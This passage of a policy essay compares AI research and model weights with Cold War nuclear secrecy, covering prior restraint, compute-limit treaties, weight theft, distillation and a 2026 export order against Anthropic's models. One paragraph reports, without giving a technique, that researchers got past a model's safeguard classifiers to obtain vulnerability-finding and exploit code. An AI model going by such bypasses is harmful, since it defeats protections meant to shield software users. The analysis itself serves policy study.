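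Such a law would run into the First Amendment, and the main precedent on software is *Bernstein v. Department of State*. In the 1990s the government regulated encryption software as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein needed a license before he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. He sued because he could not freely teach it or present it at conferences, and he won. Mark and Scher read the decision narrowly. In their view, Snuffle counted as speech because researchers used the code to explain ideas to one another, so a program that nobody used that way might not.

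On this reading, the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training AI models, because engineers write, read and discuss them and universities teach them. It probably does not protect model weights, since nobody exchanges ideas by reading trillions of numbers. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code, the form of a program that a machine reads, and say that the appeals court refused to protect it. But the court expressly left that question open, because Snuffle was not object code. Their conclusion about weights is still plausible, but it has less legal support than they suggest.

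If research is speech, an order forbidding its publication is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To get such an order, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a classified history of the Vietnam War. Even if a document is classified, the government must still persuade a judge to stop its publication.

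Mark and Scher doubt that the dangers of AI would meet this test without hard evidence. In September 2025 they saw no demonstration of those dangers comparable to what everyone knew in 1979 about the hydrogen bomb. The encryption flaws that AI companies found in 2026 are a more concrete danger than anything Mark and Scher could cite. But even a case based on those flaws would be hard to win, because the companies said there was no immediate threat.

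A rule against releasing a dangerous model would have better prospects in court than a rule against publishing a paper. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licensing system for models as an administrative restraint. Courts allow such restraints if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, a judge can review them, and the government has to justify each refusal.

Either policy would need a new statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher find no existing law that lets an agency classify AI research. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for its AI order, is meant to secure supplies for national defense, not to restrict publication. The NSA's draft rules on AI cryptography would raise the same question of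 authority if they became binding.

The statute would also have to speed up rulemaking. A significant regulation normally goes through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, separated by a public comment period of up to 180 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process, since the technology would change before an agency finished defining it.

### A ban on the research itself

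*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more drastic draft proposal from MIRI. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the higher limit.

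A limit on computing power alone would not work for long, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances frontier AI or would help anyone evade the agreement's inspections. Governments would check compliance partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers.

Scher is an author of both proposals, but they work differently. The Atomic Energy Act let American scientists continue their research but was meant to keep the results from everyone else. The draft agreement would stop the research in every country and require each government to show its rivals enough to convince them that it had stopped. That makes it closer to arms control than to nuclear secrecy. Scher and co-authors concede that there is no political will for the agreement now, that it would mean forgoing some benefits of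 AI, and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

### The case against classification

Any restriction on AI research needs a boundary, which is harder to draw than it was for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act names a kind of weapon and a few materials, and officials still struggled with technologies such as the centrifuge. AI has no comparable material to help define the boundary. A technique that makes training cheaper helps a translation program as much as a dangerous model, and the person who discovers it may not know which will benefit more. Scher and colleagues describe their restrictions as narrowly targeted but expect that the list of forbidden topics may have to grow.

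In 1946 the government already controlled most of what it was declaring secret, through its own laboratories and contractors. Since then it has rarely had to silence outsiders, and when one magazine fought back, the secret was in print within months. Today's AI research comes from companies, universities and foreign laboratories, so a law that classified it would have to silence outsiders constantly. It would depend on the same power to silence outsiders that is in the Atomic Energy Act, which has the least legal support and the worst record of any part of that law.

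No terrorist group is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon, which Mark and Scher see as a possible success of nuclear secrecy. But they admit that a bomb requires scarce materials, while much AI work needs only a computer. They also cite Jack Teixeira, who pleaded guilty to sharing Top Secret information after military documents spread through Discord chat rooms in 2023. A government that cannot always keep its own files off the internet would have great difficulty containing ideas that thousands of private researchers can work out for themselves.

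Even if classification kept AI methods secret, it would make it harder for outside researchers to find faults in models, because they need to know how the models work. This makes Warren's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb less convincing for AI. He saw no reason why voters needed the bomb's technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The investor Marc Andreessen has made the best-known claim that officials considered such a law. In December 2024, he told the journalist Bari Weiss on her podcast that he had met members of the Biden administration that spring. When he objected that the mathematics of AI was already taught everywhere, he said, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the Cold War, that those areas had stopped developing, and that it could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. He did not name the officials, and his account gives only one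 side of the conversation.

The history in this story is half right. Hunt himself writes that officials classified "whole branches of natural knowledge", and according to Secrecy News much of the research on one approach to fusion stayed secret until Hazel O'Leary released it in the 1990s. But the Cold War government also published a great deal. Hunt notes that the Commission declassified reams of studies for a 1955 conference in Geneva, whose proceedings filled sixteen volumes, and that a second conference three years later added thirty-three more, with subjects from basic physics to reactor principles. Weapons laboratories also kept working in the secret fields. The government divided physics into open and secret parts, but it did not make the science disappear.

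### Restricted Data inside AI models

The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data already covers all data about nuclear weapon design, whoever or whatever produces it. An AI model that worked out an unpublished feature of a bomb would therefore appear to have generated Restricted Data, though no court has decided this. The Act's penalties are harder to apply because they depend on what a person intended or had reason to believe. A chatbot can also gather scattered public facts and infer what is missing, as Morland did, and it can do this for anyone who asks.

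This makes it unusually hard to test what AI models know about nuclear weapons. Testers need to know the right answer to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, and most employees of AI companies are not allowed to know it. In the safety report for its o1 model, published in December 2024, OpenAI said it had used only unclassified information to test the model's nuclear knowledge. It named the born-secret doctrine as an obstacle to working with the government on these risks, and said better tests would probably need help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear arsenal.

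Anthropic does not run its own nuclear evaluations, according to its May 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4. The NNSA has assessed the company's models under a partnership that began in February 2024, and gives Anthropic only general measures and guidance. The officials face the same problem as their predecessors in 1979, because telling the company exactly which answers were correct would disclose the secret.

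In August 2025 Anthropic announced a partial solution developed with the NNSA, a filter that tries to tell dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was right 96 percent of the time in early tests. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could share with the company, so the filter looks for suspicious kinds of questions and does not need to contain the answers. This also keeps users from learning by trial and error which descriptions of a weapon are accurate, as they could if the filter blocked only accurate ones.

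## Bomb designs, bomb materials and AI model weights

Less than a week after bombing Hiroshima, the US government published a long account of how it had made the bomb. The Smyth Report, by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, explained the physics of fission and the organization of the Manhattan Project. It left out most of the engineering, chemistry and metallurgy, and did not mention implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a runaway chain reaction begins. A Russian edition came out in 1946, and the designers of the Soviet bomb read it.

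In a passage of *Restricted Data* that Rindzevičiūtė quotes, Wellerstein argues that this attention to basic physics and high-level decisions "preserved technical secrecy" about the work in between. It also obscured what chemists, metallurgists and engineers had done. Martin and Halina write in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that most of the project's $2 billion went to technical problems such as separating the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium and making plutonium.

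Vannevar Bush made a similar distinction in a memo to President Truman in late September 1945, which Wellerstein quoted to Grace. Bush wanted to exchange scientific knowledge with the Soviet Union as a step toward international control. This would not give away the bomb, he wrote, because its secret lay mainly in "the details of construction" and in manufacturing. He thought a closed system would keep the science from most American scientists and favor the Soviets, whose spies would learn more from American science than Americans would from Soviet science.

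### What Fuchs and Khan took

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence much of what the Smyth Report left out. In 1945 he described the plutonium bomb to them in detail, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed that design.

Even so, Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the Soviets used Fuchs's data to coordinate their research, check their own results and set a goal, rather than as a blueprint. One practical reason, according to the historian Michael Gordin, whom Rindzevičiūtė cites, is that Soviet epoxies, washers and solder differed from American ones, so engineers had to measure the properties of their materials even when they had the full American details. The Soviets also needed uranium and plutonium, which Fuchs's papers could not supply. Wellerstein does not estimate how much time spying saved, but his account implies that it was modest.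 Spying probably saved some time, because a team that knows a design works can skip others that do not.

The need for tacit knowledge also limits what a thief can do with documents. Wellerstein says that if someone handed him plutonium and told him to convert it chemically into another form, he would probably die trying, because he last studied chemistry in high school.

Abdul Qadeer Khan's case is harder to reconcile with Wellerstein's view that written secrets matter little. In the early 1970s Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. He copied centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, and led the program that enriched uranium for its bombs. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

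Khan's documents were valuable because they showed how to make fissile material, which a bomb design does not explain. But he also brought home his training and knowledge of the industry. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from his network, yet it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its program in 2003. Pakistan's case is consistent with Wellerstein's claim, which is only about what usually happens.

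### What a stolen model contains

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, as a scarce physical input that governments can track and withhold. The other things that go into a bomb or an AI model fit the comparison less neatly.

| | Can someone copy it? | Does it work without tacit knowledge? | Can anyone recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | No. A plant has to produce every kilogram. | No. Making a bomb from it takes skill. | Sometimes. Inspectors can count and remove it. |
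| Bomb design | Yes | No. Builders still have to make and test the parts. | No |
| Workshop skill | Slowly, by training or hiring people | It is tacit knowledge. | No, but it fades without practice. |
| AI chips | No, but customers abroad can rent their use. | Mostly. Companies sell them as finished products. | Rarely, though a supplier can end a rental. |
| Model weights | Yes, exactly and cheaply | Mostly. Running them takes chips and ordinary engineering. | Not once someone has a copy. The owner can cut off online access. |
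| Training methods | Partly, from papers and code | Only partly. Much of the skill stays with researchers. | No |

The weights of a large model can fill terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access can easily copy them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* A bomb design describes what to build, whereas weights are the product of an enormous amount of computation, so someone who steals them skips the most expensive step. It is like stealing enriched uranium along with the bomb design. This makes weights similar to Wellerstein's own counterexample, the computer virus.

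A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, and many to run thousands of copies, though usually far fewer than it took to train the model. Nor can the thief learn how to train a better model just by having the weights. The stolen model will therefore fall behind if the developer keeps improving its own, while a country that has learned to enrich uranium can go on making bombs.

Unlike uranium, chips can be used by customers who don't possess them. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Chinese companies could use restricted American chips remotely. The Department of Commerce's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* now requires a license to ship advanced chips to data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A data center that takes on such customers after receiving the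 chips also needs a license. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Keeping the weights in

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to protect the weights of the most advanced models from terrorists and other "rogue actors". They consider patching known software flaws manageable, but think it is harder to stop insiders, including people who leak for ideological reasons, without slowing the work too much. Fuchs, a committed communist, was an insider who leaked for ideological reasons.

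AI Frontiers describes five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. The highest level must withstand intelligence agencies that can assign a thousand people to an operation, recruit employees and tamper with hardware over several years. Background checks would be difficult because, by some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, says most employees do not need direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules could apply to small groups.

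A company can also keep the weights and limit who uses the model. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only about 150 vetted companies and government organizations had access, according to *From PGP to Mythos*, an article on the history of export controls. The aim was to let them repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

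On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Some of Fable's safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

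### The export order of June 2026

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this made a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

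Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and asks what was being exported. If it was the weights, the order should have affected only foreign employees, perhaps including people needed to fix the problem, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. If it was the model's answers, some might count as controlled information about cyberattacks. If it was any use of the model from abroad, the government's legal case was weaker, because export law has not traditionally covered online services. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. An essay for the Harvard Law Review adds that the department cited a provision on military intelligence in particular countries, although its order covered foreigners from all countries.

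Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that the problem is an old one, since controls on software and data have been far less effective than controls on physical goods. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further, arguing that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* suggests that access to an online model may be even harder to regulate than software.

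In one respect, though, online access was easier to control. Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours, which nobody could have done with a program people had already downloaded. The difficulty was separating permitted users from forbidden ones. Sherman's point applies much more strongly to weights that have already leaked.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned to the public the next day, after 18 days by the count in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. It also trained a new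 classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but stops harmless programming requests more often.

The Biden administration had already tried a more general control on weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some of them on the export control list, but the government never enforced it. The Department of Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in the chip regulation of November 2026. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that any new licensing system would also face the unsettled question of whether weights are speech.

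### Distillation and open weights

Others can copy some of a model's abilities even if the company guards its weights perfectly. In distillation, a developer collects a large model's answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek built its R1 model this way, using OpenAI's o1. The smaller model copies only behavior and has its own weights, so AI Frontiers is misleading when it describes distillation as partly reconstructing the weights. The article also mentions that researchers recovered actual pieces of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Nevo contrasts this with cryptography, where decades of experience show that someone can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. He knows of no comparable protection for a model in public use.

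The closest nuclear equivalent to a model's answers is probably fallout, which foreign scientists collected after tests and analyzed for clues about the bomb. But a country can stop testing and keep its bombs, while an AI company has to provide answers to earn money from its model.

Other developers publish their weights deliberately. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended the practice in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open weights let people adapt a model to their needs, keep private data on their own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also let outsiders examine the model for faults. He thought secrecy would fail to keep models from China, since they fit on a thumb drive and most technology companies are poorly defended. In his view, it would mainly deprive small companies, universities and allies of access.

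Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful case that year in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that critics should measure marginal risk, the harm someone could do with an open model beyond what closed models, search engines and other tools already allow. Most of the studies they reviewed had not measured this. Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed, used similar reasoning in June 2026 when it pointed out that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable.

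Marginal risk is a good reason to publish a model no more capable than those already available, but a poor reason to publish one well ahead of them, since the extra harm could be large and nobody can withdraw the weights. Anthropic could answer Amazon's finding with a new classifier because Fable ran on servers Anthropic controlled. The developer of an open model can release a safer version, but cannot make anyone delete the old one. Zuckerberg himself became more cautious, writing in 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it released.

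### The cost inside the fence

Secrecy can also keep information from the people who need it to make decisions. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, a 2018 forum post that draws on the historian David Rosenberg, says that Truman and his senior officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission did not know the size of the nuclear stockpile as it grew. This overstates Truman's ignorance, because Lilienthal told him the number in 1947. But that was almost two years after the United States got the bomb, and officials who planned foreign policy and war around it still lacked the figure.

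The post traces later mistakes to the same habit of secrecy. Under Eisenhower, the arsenal grew from about 1,000 weapons to 18,000, far more than his strategy required. The military's branches duplicated one another's plans. Analysts at RAND criticized the Strategic Air Command's plan to strike Soviet forces first, but the command did not share its intelligence with them and could dismiss them as uninformed. Rivalry between the services and fear of the Soviet Union surely drove the buildup too. The post recommends clear limits on what is secret, and open criticism among those with access.

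AI companies may be able to avoid some of this harm because they can lock up model weights without forbidding researchers to talk, whereas Groves had to compartmentalize ideas. They lose this advantage if they also hide training methods or test results from their own safety staff, or if the government bars employees by nationality, as it did in June.

### Does the nuclear analogy mislead?

Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that by 2026 the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons had prevailed over dozens of others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. She argues that it is misdirecting AI policy, and examines three parts of it: command and control, safety, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. She finds the comparison useful in one way, because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. An American president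 can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model.

But a nuclear strike kills people directly, while a released model does harm later, through how people use it. Gibbons quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to releasing a powerful, general technology to the public. The table supports her. The Smyth Report was also released to the public, but its readers still needed uranium, factories and skilled workers to build a bomb, whereas people who download a model's weights need only enough chips to run it.

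The analogy fits physical inputs better. Chips are scarce and hard to make, and governments can track them, though the resemblance to uranium is weaker because chips can be rented. Training methods are also fairly close to bomb makers' workshop skill, because both depend on experienced people. Martin and Halina objected in about 2019 that the Manhattan Project had settled science and a clear goal, while AI had neither. That is a reasonable objection to a crash AI program, but it has little bearing on how to guard an existing model.

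The comparison with the bomb is most misleading for model weights, because it suggests weights are like a blueprint. Four years passed between Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb and the Soviet test. A government that expects a similar delay after a model is stolen could be badly surprised, since a thief who already has the chips might have it running within days.
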